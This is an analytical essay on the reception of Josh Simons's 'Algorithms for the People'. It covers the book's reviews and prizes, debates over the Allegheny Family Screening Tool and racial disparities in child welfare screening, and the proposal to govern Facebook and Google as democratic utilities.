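# Reception and criticism of Josh Simons's "Algorithms for the People"

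## The book and the record of its reception

*Algorithms for the People: Democracy in the Age of AI* is a work of political theory by Josh Simons, a British writer and former Labour politician. It is about machine learning, software that finds patterns in past data and uses them to predict, rank or classify new cases. Police forces use such software to decide where to send officers, judges use it when deciding whom to release on bail, and Facebook and Google use it to rank what people see. Simons (2023) argues that the choices behind these systems are political and that the citizens of a democracy should help make them. Princeton University Press published the hardcover on 10 January 2023 and the paperback on 8 July 2025, according to the distributor Ingram Academic.

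The book grew out of Simons's doctoral dissertation in government at Harvard. According to a profile from his final year as a student, on the website of CRASSH, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, he was studying why, and in what sense, it is political to use statistics in making decisions. He was pursuing this question in two areas of law, equality and civil rights law on one side and antitrust and public utility law, as it might apply to technology companies, on the other. The book keeps that division, with a first half on decisions about individuals and a second on Facebook and Google. Simons had worked on Facebook's Responsible AI team as a visiting research scientist and advised the Labour Party on policy, and he held a research fellowship in political theory at Harvard.

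From 2022 Simons ran Labour Together, a think tank close to the Labour Party's leadership, and in July 2024 he became MP for Makerfield. He became a minister in September 2025, left the government in March 2026 and gave up his seat that May.

### The argument in order

Simons starts from the choices involved in designing a predictive tool: what outcome to predict, which past data to use, which variables to include, and how high a score must be before anyone acts on it. One of his main examples, which he takes from the work of Virginia Eubanks, is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), software that scores reports of possible child maltreatment in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Lily Hu explains the procedure in *Boston Review* (2024). A call screener enters the details of a report and the software returns a score. If the score is above one threshold, the case becomes a "mandatory screen-in",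 and if it is below another, the default is to screen the case out. Caseworkers can override either result, but the county documents and reviews the overrides.

If the county sets those thresholds low, more families will face investigators who find nothing, but if it sets them high, it will miss more children who are in danger. Statistics alone can't determine where the thresholds belong, so someone has to weigh one kind of mistake against the other. Simons calls prediction political in this sense.

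His second, less familiar point is that an institution building such a tool has to spell out goals that its staff may never have put into words. This gives democracies a chance to debate those goals, but the technology also helps institutions avoid scrutiny, because the debate now takes place in technical and quantitative language that few citizens can follow. Simons writes that machine learning "both amplifies and obscures the power" of those who use it.

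Simons identifies two promises that make machine learning attractive to institutions, efficiency and fairness. In a related paper, *A More Equal Future?*, Simons and Frankel report the enthusiasts' claim that data-driven decisions are fairer because they leave less room for human prejudice, irrationality and error. Simons replies that the data reflect past inequalities. In predictive policing, for example, police records depend partly on where officers have patrolled, so a model trained on them will tend to send officers back to the same districts. The officers will find more offences there, and the new records will appear to confirm the model's predictions. Simons calls this a "pernicious feedback loop", a phrase quoted in Klikauer's (2025) *Review of Josh Simons' Book "Algorithms for the People"*.

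Researchers often define fairness as a statistical condition, such as equal error rates for Black and white defendants. A test of that kind compares a model's predictions with recorded outcomes, but it cannot show whether those records are a just basis for the decision. Simons also criticizes anti-discrimination law where it works through individual rights and remedies. Such law responds to particular complaints, and he does not want the sum of those complaints to determine how institutions use prediction across a whole society.

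He replaces both with political equality, the ideal that citizens share in deciding their common life and are protected from domination. Much of this draws on the American philosopher John Dewey, who thought of democracy as a shared and unfinished activity. Simons holds that every institution in a democracy has some responsibility for political equality, but that this responsibility differs between institutions, so nobody can turn the ideal into a formula. He proposes an AI Equality Act, which would require institutions to show that they had made reasonable efforts to keep their decision systems from compounding social inequality and, in some contexts, that the systems reduce it. The burden would fall on the institution from the start, so a person harmed by the system would not need to bring a case first.

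The second half of the book applies the same ideal to companies. Facebook's newsfeed selects and orders the posts each user sees, and Google's PageRank helps decide which websites appear first in search results. Simons writes that sites owned by the two companies account for more than 70 per cent of internet traffic, and that Facebook has 2.9 billion users. He describes the companies' hold over the digital public sphere, the online spaces where citizens find information and argue about common affairs, as infrastructural power. By this he means control over systems that other people depend on, and he says neither competitors nor voters can check it.

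American law has long treated some private businesses that control something essential as public utilities, on which the state imposes special duties such as fair access. Simons adapts this idea from the antimonopoly thinkers of the Progressive and New Deal eras. He thinks ordinary utility regulation would itself threaten political equality, because it would give state-appointed officials authority over the channels of public debate. He therefore argues that Facebook and Google should become democratic utilities, in which citizens take part in governance alongside the regulators.

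He concludes that no such arrangement will be neutral. Some interests and values will prevail in any ranking or scoring system, and he cares less about which ones prevail at a given moment than about whether citizens have standing procedures for questioning and revising them.

### Seven reviews

The earliest review on record came from outside political theory. Shaza Arif (2023), a research assistant at the Centre for Aerospace & Security Studies in Islamabad, wrote it for the centre's journal. Reviews by Benjamin Gregg (2024), of the University of Texas at Austin, and Roel Boumans (2024), in a Dutch journal of communication science, followed by March 2024. Hu's long essay appeared that autumn, a few months after Simons entered Parliament. In 2025, Thomas Klikauer, of Western Sydney University, reviewed the book, and Stone published a review article, *The Political Philosophy of Machine Learning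 for the Here and Now*. PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers' work, lists Stone's article in the *European Journal of Political Theory*. Christina Neumayer reviewed the book for the journal *Communications* at about the same time.

| Reviewer | Where | When | Field | Overall verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arif | *Journal of Aerospace & Security Studies* | 27 December 2023 | Security studies | Favourable: "a worthwhile read" |
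| Gregg | *The Review of Politics* | 8 January 2024 | Politics | None in the public entry |
| Boumans | *Tijdschrift voor Communicatiewetenschap* | March 2024 | Communication science | None in the public entry |
| Hu | *Boston Review* | Autumn 2024 | Philosophy | Very favourable ("excellent book"), with a sustained objection |
| Klikauer | *tripleC* | 19 May 2025 | Critical media studies | Favourable, above all on the writing |
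| Stone | *European Journal of Political Theory* | 2025 | Political philosophy | Favourable: prefers Simons's approach to a rival's |
| Neumayer | *Communications* | About 2025 | Communication research | None in the public entry |

The entries for Gregg, Boumans and Neumayer have no abstract. They are evidence that scholars of politics and communication noticed the book, but they should not be counted as for or against it. The four known verdicts are all positive, though they differ a good deal in weight.

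Hu's essay is the strongest evidence that the book received serious attention, because it works through the book's central example and disputes it rather than only offering praise. She counts Simons's treatment "among the most clarifying discussions" of how to build better institutions out of people and machines, and she accepts the political stakes he attaches to infrastructural power. She also disagrees with him at length, mainly because he compares the software with an idealised human caseworker and so risks blaming algorithms for dangers that already existed in the institutions.

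The reviews by Arif and Klikauer are four pages each and mostly summarize the book. Arif thinks Simons's best insight is that decisions based on historical data may fail to anticipate change and may tie a society to the way things already are. She recommends the book to policymakers, but says some readers may find its structure not very engaging. She also objects that the title suggests a general study of AI and democracy, while the text is mostly about Facebook and Google.

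Klikauer writes from well to Simons's left, and teases him as a Harvard-trained liberal who has discovered monopoly about 160 years after Marx. He still finds the book "highly readable and exquisitely argued", and thinks it sensible to treat the two companies as utilities. He estimates that two thirds of the text covers problems with machine learning and one third covers democratic remedies, and he thinks Simons retells too many familiar cases. He also observes that Simons promises "a political theory of machine learning" in the introduction but never fully develops it. Klikauer partly excuses this because such a theory would need its own book. But the complaint is more serious than his tone suggests, because the reforms in the later chapters depend on the theory in the earlier ones.

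According to the abstract, Stone compares Simons with Mathias Risse, author of *Political Theory of the Digital Age*, finds value in both, and prefers Simons's approach for anyone who wants political philosophy to guide the use of technology.

The reviews span a wide range of fields for a first book. But none of the seven appeared in a journal of law, economics or computer science, even though Simons proposes a statute, a new regulator and a new kind of utility. The reviewers are mostly people best placed to judge the book's political theory. None of them specializes in utility regulation, and specialists in that field might have the most to say about whether the proposals in the second half would work.

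### Prizes and quoted praise

The firmer of the book's two distinctions is a PROSE Award, one of the prizes the Association of American Publishers gives each year to scholarly books. *The 2024 PROSE Awards* (2024) lists it as the winner in Engineering and Technology, a surprising category. It beat two finalists, Mark Jacobson's *No Miracles Needed*, on clean energy, and Christoph Becker's *Insolvent*, on computing and sustainability. Government and Politics and Philosophy were separate categories with different winners. The award therefore recognizes an outstanding book about technology and does not rank Simons among that year's political theorists.

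The book was also named one of the Outstanding Academic Titles of 2023 by *Choice*, the reviewing magazine of the Association of College and Research Libraries. Choice (2023) picked 499 books from 109 publishers, out of several thousand that it had reviewed. Only subscribers receive the complete list, so the public evidence that Simons is on it comes from his publisher, Princeton University Press, whose *Best of 2023* list gives the label to his book and more than thirty of its other titles. There is no particular reason to doubt the publisher, but the honour is modest because so many books receive it. It marks a book as one that academic libraries should own. Since the editors choose only from books the magazine has reviewed, the listing also implies an eighth review, written for librarians. The publisher's publicity quotes one line from it, "An important contribution," which The Portobello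 Bookshop reproduces on its page for the book.

This esteem comes from scholars, librarians and publishers, and does not measure influence on policy. Evidence of influence would be, for example, a bill that borrowed from the AI Equality Act or a regulator who adopted the idea of a democratic utility. Simons's own time in office does not show such influence either, because the government's entry for his 2026 post, Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, lists digital ID as the minister's responsibility, which is a different subject from the governance of Facebook and Google.

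The same publicity quotes the best-known person associated with the book, the Harvard historian Jill Lepore, in *The New Yorker*: "Extremely thoughtful." The quotation very probably comes from Lepore's *The Artificial State* (4 November 2024), an essay on what algorithms have done to American civic life. *New Yorker Article Explores Civic Life in the Machine Age*, from Harvard's Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics, confirms that the essay features Simons, a former fellow of the centre, along with Risse and the law professor Lawrence Lessig. The only evidence for the quotation itself is the publisher's attribution. If accurate, it is a passing compliment in an essay on a larger subject, and it does not show which parts of the argument Lepore found thoughtful.

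The newspaper Arab News also featured the book on 25 November, in *What We Are Reading Today* (2024), but the item repeats the publisher's description and is not a review.

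## Whether the danger lies in algorithms or in institutions

In her *Boston Review* essay, Hu accepts most of what Simons says about the politics of machine learning but questions how much of the danger he describes comes from the technology.

Simons argues that machine learning amplifies the power of institutions, mostly through scale and speed. An institution can apply one model to millions of people, so any flaw in the model reaches all of them. He thinks machine learning also obscures that power, because the judgments behind a model come under a "veil of scientific authority". The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) has a similar worry. Its audit of the AFST, *The Devil is in the Details*, examines how design choices can function as policy decisions. The ACLU of Florida warns that a tool's design can make the same people look more or less in need of investigation, and that the public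 may then take the result for science.

Allegheny County's experience fits Simons's hope that building a model will bring an institution's unstated values into the open. The first version of the AFST predicted whether a court would remove a child from home within two years and whether someone would report the child again. The county later dropped the second prediction because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. It also stopped using a family's receipt of public assistance as a predictor. It is much easier for people to debate whether being on benefits should affect a family's score than to debate how two dozen call screeners privately weigh it.

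Hu notes that other writers have paid less attention to this idea. She finds a "refreshing optimism about democratic self-governance" in Simons's wider argument. She also thinks algorithms make existing systems easier to audit, which makes it easier to see those systems as open to change.

### One report, with the software and without it

Suppose a teacher phones the county about an 8-year-old girl who comes to school hungry and says that she and her 13-year-old brother are often alone at night. The county can choose whether to investigate because the allegation is of neglect. If the teacher alleged abuse, Pennsylvania law would require an investigation whatever the software showed. The screener checks the details, adds everyone in the household to the report and runs the AFST. The tool uses county records, such as earlier reports and jail bookings, to estimate the risk that a judge will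 order each child's removal from home within two years, then converts that estimate into a score from 1 to 20. If the girl scores 11 and her brother, who has been in foster care before, scores 19, the whole report gets the higher score.

Under the rules in Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), a score of 18 to 20, with a child under 16 in the home, triggers a "high-risk protocol". The screener sees that label instead of a number, and the default is to screen the report in, which means the county will investigate. A supervisor can still screen it out. If the brother had scored 16, the screener would have seen the number and there would have been no default. If he had scored 12 or less, the default would have been to screen the report out, since both children are at least seven. The investigator who visits the family never sees the score.

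Before August 2016, the same call would have gone to a screener who could open the same records but had little guidance on how to weigh them. The county had no way to confirm that anyone had looked. In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) report from conversations with screeners and supervisors that they relied mainly on the children's ages and the allegation. The brother's time in foster care might have decided the outcome, or it might never have come up. One screener might have put the allegation down to poverty and screened the report out, while another sent an investigator. Neither would normally have learned what happened to the family.

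By the county's account, screeners working without the model sent investigators to 48 per cent of the lowest-risk families and turned away a quarter of the highest-risk reports. The model assigned those risk categories to old reports retrospectively, so the figures partly measure how far screeners departed from the model. But according to the county's *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), about half of the high-scoring children whom staff screened in went into foster care within two years. Only one per cent of the lowest-risk cases that staff screened in led to a placement.

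### Hu's objection, and what Simons can say back

Hu first disputes Simons's claim that machine learning raises the stakes, which he bases mostly on the number of people affected. She argues that decisions about child abuse and neglect always had high stakes for the families concerned, who are disproportionately poor and nonwhite, and that the public had just as much reason to care when caseworkers decided alone. In her view, the technology "does not raise but rather reveals" the stakes. She adds that counting up harms fits poorly with a theory built on democratic decision-making.

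The figures from Allegheny County support her. The share of calls that staff screened in rose by less than a percentage point in the tool's first year, so if amplification means more families under investigation, it hardly happened there. Simons could make a better argument that a fault in the model affects the whole office, whereas twenty-three screeners will make different mistakes. From August 2016 to December 2017, a technical glitch gave some reports the wrong score. The screeners contained much of the error. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that screeners' decisions matched the correct scores better than the wrong ones on their screens.

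Hu also objects to how Simons portrays the caseworker in his thought experiment. He imagines the tool displacing someone with "empathy" and "contextual knowledge" who is committed to learning about the history of racism in the American welfare system. The book's abstract, on the website of the Edmond & Lily Safra Center, similarly describes prediction tools as reducing the room for "judgment, empathy, and creativity". Hu points out that real caseworkers have bad days, low pay and unconscious biases, and work in a bureaucracy where they may feel powerless. She finds the same assumption in Eubanks's *Automating Inequality* (2018), which raises the concern that the algorithm will train the caseworkers it is supposed to support. She says neither writer considers that a caseworker might do better with the score than without it.

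The evidence on Eubanks's worry is mixed but mostly reassuring. In the AFST's first full year, staff investigated only 63 per cent of the reports that the software had marked as "mandatory" to screen in. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman 2026) used verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers disregarded middling scores, paid attention to very high or low ones, and were unlikely to change a decision to fit the score. When they disagreed with it, they said the algorithm relied too much on a family's history and took no account of context. However, the county's 2024 review of research acknowledges that some Allegheny screeners felt pressure to follow the score. Many did not know how the tool they used every day calculated it, and some reran it with slightly different data to find out. This is decent evidence for Simons's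 claim about obscurity.

Hu then cites the scholar Dorothy Roberts, who describes American child welfare as "benevolent terror" against the communities it claims to serve. According to Hu, Roberts says that administrators, therapists and investigators benefit financially from removing children, and that caseworkers search homes alongside police officers, rarely with a warrant. Roberts sees the whole system as an extension of policing and prisons. Hu argues that if Simons had started from her account, the caseworker in his thought experiment would have been more like an unsympathetic police officer, and taking discretion away from that person could look like a gain.

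This is the strongest step in Hu's argument, but it also counts against the software. The AFST's developers trained it to predict court-ordered removals. If Roberts is right that the system removes many children unjustly, the model has learned from those injustices, and replacing the officer with the model may not help much. Hu comes close to saying this herself. She writes that any assessment of a particular tool rests on contestable assumptions about what the institution is for and how well it works now, and that focusing on "bad apples" or on technical features will mislead.

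Hu concludes that Simons frames the choice too narrowly. He presents it as a choice among machine learning models with different values built in, while she thinks it is a choice among whole systems of people and software, including the old ones. On her view, keeping an old system is as political as adopting a new one. Oregon's human services department stopped using an algorithm after critics raised concerns about its effect on Black families. By Hu's reasoning, whatever procedure replaced it deserved the same scrutiny.

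Simons's book contains replies to Hu's objection, some of which Hu quotes. He says democratic governance could ensure that institutions use algorithmic tools "to empower experienced staff and promote social equality", so he doesn't think software must displace human judgment. He also says that citizens have to argue in public about what each institution is for. His hope of surfacing hidden values also implies that those values already influenced decisions when people made them alone. Hu's objection therefore corrects his main example more than his theory.

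The remark about experienced staff is only a partial answer to her, however, because it assumes that the staff should have more power, which someone persuaded by Roberts would deny.

### What studies of the Allegheny tool found

Separate research into racial disparities in AFST decisions includes the kind of comparison Hu asks for, but none of the reviewers draws on it.

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared what workers using the tool actually decided with what would have happened if the software had decided alone. For the hypothetical, they assumed that the software would screen in every child with a score of 15 or more. They also observed and interviewed 13 screeners and supervisors. The county then supplied better data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How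 Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*, reran the figures:

| Who decides | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool, January 2015 to July 2016 | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool, August 2016 to May 2018 | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| The tool alone, same period (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

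The interviews suggest that workers narrowed the software's gap by looking at each report as a whole and adjusting for what the score left out. This partly vindicates Simons's caseworker. But the county has never let the software decide alone, and the cut-off of 15 produces one of the largest gaps of any the researchers tried, although workers' decisions were less disparate than the software's at every cut-off from 10 up. The tool alone was more accurate than workers using it in the original analysis but slightly less accurate with the new data, so the researchers stopped drawing a conclusion about accuracy.

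Rittenhouse and colleagues asked instead whether the tool improved on unaided people. They compared 79,725 neglect reports from before and after its introduction, between January 2010 and September 2019. Before the AFST, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to screen in a report involving a Black child than one involving only white children. (The researchers left out reports involving neither.) Afterwards, the gap shrank by 3.3 points. It shrank most among reports scoring 18 to 20, by 6 points, or about two thirds of the earlier gap in that range. Individual screeners also varied less, as one would expect from Hu's description of human judgment as moody and inconsistent.

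There are reasons for caution. The overall gap partly widened again in later years, though the improvement among high-scoring reports lasted. A before-and-after comparison also assumes that nothing else affected the treatment of Black and white families differently at the same time. Two of the three researchers, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, built the AFST under contract and still work with the county. The researchers' estimate of the tool's benefit is larger than the change of less than one point in the table above, perhaps partly because they covered a longer period and counted reports instead of children.

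Together, the studies favour Hu's way of posing the problem. People with the tool did no worse on this measure than people without it, and possibly better, while the tool alone would have done much worse than either. Rittenhouse and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to the high-risk protocol, which makes investigation the default above a certain score. County officials chose this policy, and it is the sort of choice Simons wants citizens to debate. The design may matter elsewhere too. *Better Together?* (2025), by Grimon and Mills, reports a randomised experiment in Colorado with a different tool, which gave workers scores but set no default. Access to the scores reduced racial disparities mainly among low-risk children.

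Allegheny County still uses the AFST, according to its *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page, and has helped other jurisdictions that were considering similar software.

### Whether the AI Equality Act answers Hu

Simons's AI Equality Act would place what he calls "positive equality duties" on every institution that uses predictive tools. Allegheny County, for example, would have to show that it had made reasonable efforts to keep its screening system from compounding inequality.

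The AFST shows why Simons wants duties that apply from the start. An Associated Press report carried by WESA (2023), Pittsburgh's public radio station, described several civil rights complaints about the tool from the autumn of 2022, six years after the county adopted it. According to ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?*, a lawyer complained to the Justice Department on behalf of one family, alleging disability discrimination, and filed or helped with similar claims for two others. Only screeners and their supervisors can see the scores, so most families would struggle to know whether they had grounds for a complaint. Simons's proposal would have required the county to examine the effect on disabled parents without waiting for one of them to object.

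The Act addresses part of Hu's objection because its duties cover "decision-making systems", which is broad enough to include the screeners, the default rules and the overrides as well as the software. But as Hu describes it, the Act applies only to institutions that use predictive tools. Allegheny County would have had no duties under it before 2016, despite the racial gap in its decisions, and an agency today could avoid them by giving up its software. If Hu is right that the old procedures are just as political, the duties should cover these decisions whether people or software make them.

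The word "compound" also implies a comparison, so whether the AFST passes depends on the baseline set in law. The tool does reasonably well against the county's earlier practice but fails against a standard of equal treatment. Rittenhouse and colleagues estimate that staff were still 6 to 7 points more likely to screen in reports involving Black children than reports involving white children with the same potential for future maltreatment.

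Someone who shares Roberts's view might reject both baselines. The researchers think the tool narrowed the gap partly by leading the county to investigate more white families at high risk of having a child removed. A regulator could count that as progress towards equality, while Roberts's readers could see it as a harmful institution extending its reach. In discussion groups that researchers held with parents, lawyers, social workers and others, some participants said the county should spend the money on families instead. People could not raise that proposal through a duty to reduce disparities, but it fits well within the public argument about what institutions are for that Simons also calls for.

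## The proposal to govern Facebook and Google as democratic utilities

Allegheny County's screening office already answers to elected officials, so a law like the AI Equality Act would only add to its duties. But Facebook and Google answer mainly to their owners. Simons and Dipayan Ghosh, who ran a project on digital platforms at Harvard, began working on how to change that before Simons finished his doctorate. *Utilities for Democracy* (Simons and Ghosh, 2020) set out an early version of the book's plan for democratic utilities.

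Brookings, the Washington think tank that published the paper, disclosed that Simons was a paid consultant to Facebook through his research post there. Ghosh had advised the company on privacy and public policy from 2015 to 2017. Facebook and Google also gave Brookings general funding, though Brookings says that Facebook had no role in producing or reviewing the paper. The paper does not obviously favour either company, since it calls for binding duties, tougher scrutiny of mergers and a lower burden of proof for people who bring antitrust cases. But readers should know about these financial ties, particularly because the paper treats breaking the companies up as a tool with limited uses.

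### The test for a public utility

Since the 1970s, people have mostly used "public utility" for natural monopolies, such as water companies, whose pipes would be wasteful to duplicate. Simons and Ghosh return to an older test from *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), in which the Supreme Court let Illinois cap what grain warehouses charged because they were "affected with a public interest". Under this test, whether a company is a utility depends on which activities its infrastructure supports and how vulnerable people are when the company alone controls it. A company can therefore be a utility even if it has competitors.

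According to one study that Simons and Ghosh cite, 95 per cent of search traffic goes to sites on the first page of results, and a third goes to the first site. A campaign group on the second page therefore has almost no chance of reaching a voter who searches Google for information about a ballot measure, and it can't appeal its ranking. This is an example of what Simons calls infrastructural power, a term that the legal scholar K. Sabeel Rahman also applied to Google, Facebook and Amazon in a talk recorded as Data & Society's *Databite No. 105*.

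The older test for a public utility is very broad. In 1926 the economist John Maurice Clark counted flood prevention, public health and the Federal Reserve as utilities. Simons and Ghosh accept this breadth and say that a utility's duties should vary with the public interest at stake. That is reasonable, but it means that calling Facebook a utility does very little to determine how to govern it.

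Simons's claim that the two companies account for more than 70 per cent of internet traffic is weakly supported. The figure also appears in the 2020 paper, where the notes attribute it to a blogger's 2017 analysis of data from one analytics company, Parse.ly, and acknowledge that Senator Elizabeth Warren caused controversy by using it. The paper also reports that Google's search results supplied just over half of the outside traffic to news websites, and Facebook another 27 per cent. These narrower figures are easier to defend and would serve Simons's argument just as well, because his test concerns public debate and not the internet as a whole.

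Simons writes that Facebook and Google "mould the minds of billions of citizens". Huq (2025), in *Islands of Algorithmic Integrity*, reviews the research and finds little sign of this among ordinary users. In one experiment, people who stayed off Facebook or Instagram for several weeks before the 2020 American election showed no significant change in polarization or in how they voted. In another, users whose Facebook feed was switched to reverse chronological order saw more untrustworthy content, but their polarization and political knowledge stayed the same. Huq finds better evidence of harm from small groups at the extremes. His essay is about regulation in the American states and the European Union and is not a response to Simons, but anyone defending the book would have to address these results.

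It is easier to show that the companies have power over institutions. *Big Tech, Algorithmic Power, and Democratic Control*, by the political theorist Ugur Aytac, gives the example of Facebook's 2016 change to its algorithm, which favoured posts from friends and family and made publishers much less visible. An experiment lasting a few weeks would not detect such a change's effect on newspapers. Simons and Ghosh also argue that one company's unilateral control over the channels of public debate is objectionable in a democracy whatever the company does with it. This argument needs no evidence about voters' minds, so it is a better foundation for the proposal than the claim about moulding minds.

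### Who should decide what people see

Simons and Ghosh accept that utilities need regulators, but they don't want federal agencies to decide how public debate should run. A railway regulator can rely on broad agreement that trains should carry many people efficiently and on fair terms, but there is no such agreement about what belongs at the top of a newsfeed.

Their own example shows the difficulty of giving an ordinary utility regulator power over such decisions. During the protests after the killing of George Floyd in 2020, President Trump posted that "when the looting starts, the shooting starts". Twitter hid the post for glorifying violence, while Facebook took no action. Under such a regulator, officials in Trump's own government might have had to rule on the president's speech. Aytac compares this kind of arrangement to a defendant choosing the jury, and adds that politicians would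 have a strong incentive to use control of ranking to stay in power.

Simons and Ghosh would have the law require a process and leave the contested judgements to its participants. Facebook would regularly bring in citizen juries, groups of ordinary people who hear evidence and reason towards a judgement, when designing its most sensitive moderation algorithms. Regulators could also occasionally require larger juries on basic questions, such as the treatment of political advertising. Mini-publics, small assemblies usually selected at random to reflect the wider population, would meet monthly. Federal regulators and company executives would agree on each meeting's agenda, and the public could see recordings of the discussions.

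The paper adds three more conventional duties:

- **Public values.** The companies would have to respect rules on matters such as equal access, privacy and non-discrimination. If women have tended to click on advertisements for lower-paid jobs, a model that predicts clicks will go on showing them those jobs. Facebook would have to redesign it.
- **Transparency.** Citizens would get a plain account of how ranking works, with statistics on its effects. Regulators could demand the training data and the outcomes that a model predicts.
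- **Firewalls.** The companies would have to separate the people who govern public debate from the business of selling advertisements, as newspapers have tried to keep editors apart from advertising departments.

The first of these duties blurs the distinction Simons and Ghosh want to draw. A regulator checking whether Google's search provides equal access has to decide what equal access means for a list in which only one site can come first. Officials would therefore make some judgements about ranking even with citizens' juries in place.

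The 2020 paper mentioned only "new regulatory authorities". The book proposes a specific one, the AI Platforms Agency, which makes the problem more pressing. Simons distrusts state-appointed regulators with power over public debate, yet he wants to create another regulator. He can defend this if the agency mainly ensures that the companies consult citizens and act on what they hear. Much would depend on who appoints its leaders and whether a jury could overrule them. Klikauer's and Hu's reviews do not discuss the agency.

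Klikauer approves of the utility idea, but his summary leaves out much of what is distinctive about it. His abstract says the proposal would mean state regulation. He quotes Simons on "democratic governance" and on reforming the administrative state, but he never mentions juries, assemblies or mini-publics, and "democratic utilities" appears only as a chapter title. A reader of the summary would think Simons wants to treat Facebook like the sewage system, an approach Simons considers dangerous.

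This weakens Klikauer's joke that Simons, like "all good liberals", believes everything will be fine once the state regulates capitalism. Klikauer's jibe about monopoly is also a little unfair, because Simons and Ghosh say their case does not depend on whether the companies are natural monopolies. Ghosh relies more heavily on monopoly when speaking for himself. In a 2020 interview for CJR's *Can we make Facebook and Google "democratic utilities?"*, he began with Facebook's market share, while Simons talked about the social and political power that comes from controlling infrastructure.

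Klikauer's more serious complaint is about ownership. In a nearly identical version of his text on ZNetwork, a left-wing website, he raises the possibility of replacing the companies with a cooperative. A socialist could fairly ask why the 2020 paper leaves them as private businesses with new obligations.

### Whether the reforms can stand up to the profit motive

Hu raises a related doubt in her Boston Review essay. She also has a more philosophical doubt about Simons's emphasis on procedures over particular outcomes. She argues that democracy is also an end in itself, and that people need the power to live by the values they choose as well as to debate them.

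Suppose a citizens' jury concludes that Facebook should stop boosting posts that make people angry. The company agrees, loses revenue, and a year later persuades a second jury to relax the rule. If the company won because it could pay for better experts and a publicity campaign, the citizens haven't governed themselves in any sense Hu would accept, even though the procedure worked as designed and involved plenty of reflection and revision.

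Simons has a partial answer, because his ideal of political equality rules out domination. He could say that the second jury failed because the company dominated it. So he does care about outcomes, although his emphasis on procedure makes him sound as if he doesn't. He still needs to explain how citizens would recognize domination in a process that looks fair, and who would correct it.

Hu also doubts that firewalls, assemblies and better corporate decision-making would be enough, though she does not rule it out. She expects a fight, and thinks that if the main obstacle to democratic control is an economy driven by profit, Simons may understate the task when he says only in passing that we should "prioritize democracy over capitalism".

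The 2020 paper is tougher on this point than Hu's description of the book might suggest. In its notes, Simons and Ghosh write that corporate promises erode without "a credible threat of force", and they treat antitrust as a partner to utility regulation. They would presume that any merger by a dominant platform harms competition unless the company shows otherwise. They point out that broadcasters who fail to serve the public interest can in some cases lose their rights. Simons told CJR that railways and oil trusts had created similar concentrations of power, and that the Progressives had found ways to think about the threat to democracy. The precedent is encouraging, but the Progressives had a mass movement behind them. The paper quotes the historian Richard Hofstadter's 1967 complaint that the United States still had antitrust prosecutions but no longer had an antitrust movement.

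The firewall looks like the weakest part of the proposal. Advertising supplied more than 98 per cent of Facebook's revenue when Simons and Ghosh were writing. A team behind a firewall might ignore advertisers day to day, but the company would still need advertising money to pay salaries, and executives would notice if the team's decisions drove users away.

Writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2020, Rahman and his fellow legal scholar Zephyr Teachout also proposed treating the platforms as public utilities, but their central rule is that no essential infrastructure should be funded by surveillance or targeted advertising. They compare the platforms to a public library funded by tracking its visitors, which would try to keep people inside for as long as possible, install listening devices and put the most outrageous books at the front. They think content moderation would no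 more fix the platforms than arguing over individual books would fix that library. They also expect surveillance and inflammatory content to persist even if governments break up the companies.

Their proposal is a better response to Hu's doubt than the firewall, because it changes how the companies make money. But untargeted advertisements also earn more when people stay longer, so the companies would still have some incentive to provoke people. Someone would also still have to decide how to order a feed, which is what Simons's juries are for. The two proposals would work better together than either would alone.

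Another economic worry is that regulation protects the companies it is supposed to restrain. The writer Cory Doctorow, whom CJR quoted alongside its interview, said that laws on hate speech and similar harms shield big platforms from competition when compliance costs are high, because smaller rivals can't afford them. The objection has less force against Simons's proposal, which would impose duties on Facebook and Google but not on a start-up with fifty employees.

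### How much power to give citizens

The 2020 paper says that juries and mini-publics would inform decisions, educate citizens and build legitimacy. It does not clearly say that the companies must obey these bodies. Aytac cites the paper and describes its citizen councils as similar to his own, but notes how briefly it treats them. He supplies much of the missing detail.

Aytac's Citizen Boards of Governance would sit inside the companies. Organizers would choose members by lot, in proportion to the main groups in the population, and the members could make binding decisions about sorting and recommendation algorithms. Experts would argue opposing sides before each board, so that the company's engineers could not control what members learned, and a board could recruit its own experts to redesign the system. Each board would deal with only one subject, because ordinary people can't master everything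 a technology company does. Aytac prefers a lottery to elections because lobbyists can't influence a lottery and members can't run for another term.

He also argues against relying on breaking up the companies. A social network is useful as a public forum partly because so many people are on it, and smaller networks would still have corporate owners. Letting users buy their own algorithms would spread power more widely, but he fears it would leave citizens with less in common to argue about.

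The philosopher Cristina Lafont, whom Aytac cites, argues that mini-publics should not make policy because voters can't remove their members. This old objection is more serious when mini-publics have binding power. It applies less to Simons's vaguer arrangement, but only because his juries might have no real power.

Johannes Himmelreich argues in *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), which is not about Simons's book, that public participation of this kind often duplicates institutions that democracies already have, and that it takes time and resources that some people can spare much more easily than others. The duplication objection fits a county welfare office fairly well, but it is weaker against Facebook because no elected body oversees its ranking system. The burden on participants is a real problem for monthly assemblies, though paying members and choosing them by lot would reduce it.

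Facebook tried a cruder method in 2009, when it began letting users vote on changes to its policies. It gave up about three years later, after fewer than one user in a thousand took part in the final ballot. Random selection has the advantage of not needing millions of people to care about terms of service, but it leaves nearly everyone out. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticizes research on AI and democracy for concentrating on lotteries and deliberation instead of the lasting publics that shape collective behaviour. The same criticism could be made of Simons. A jury that meets for a weekend and disbands has little chance of winning the fight that Hu expects, unless parties, unions or campaign groups take up its conclusions.

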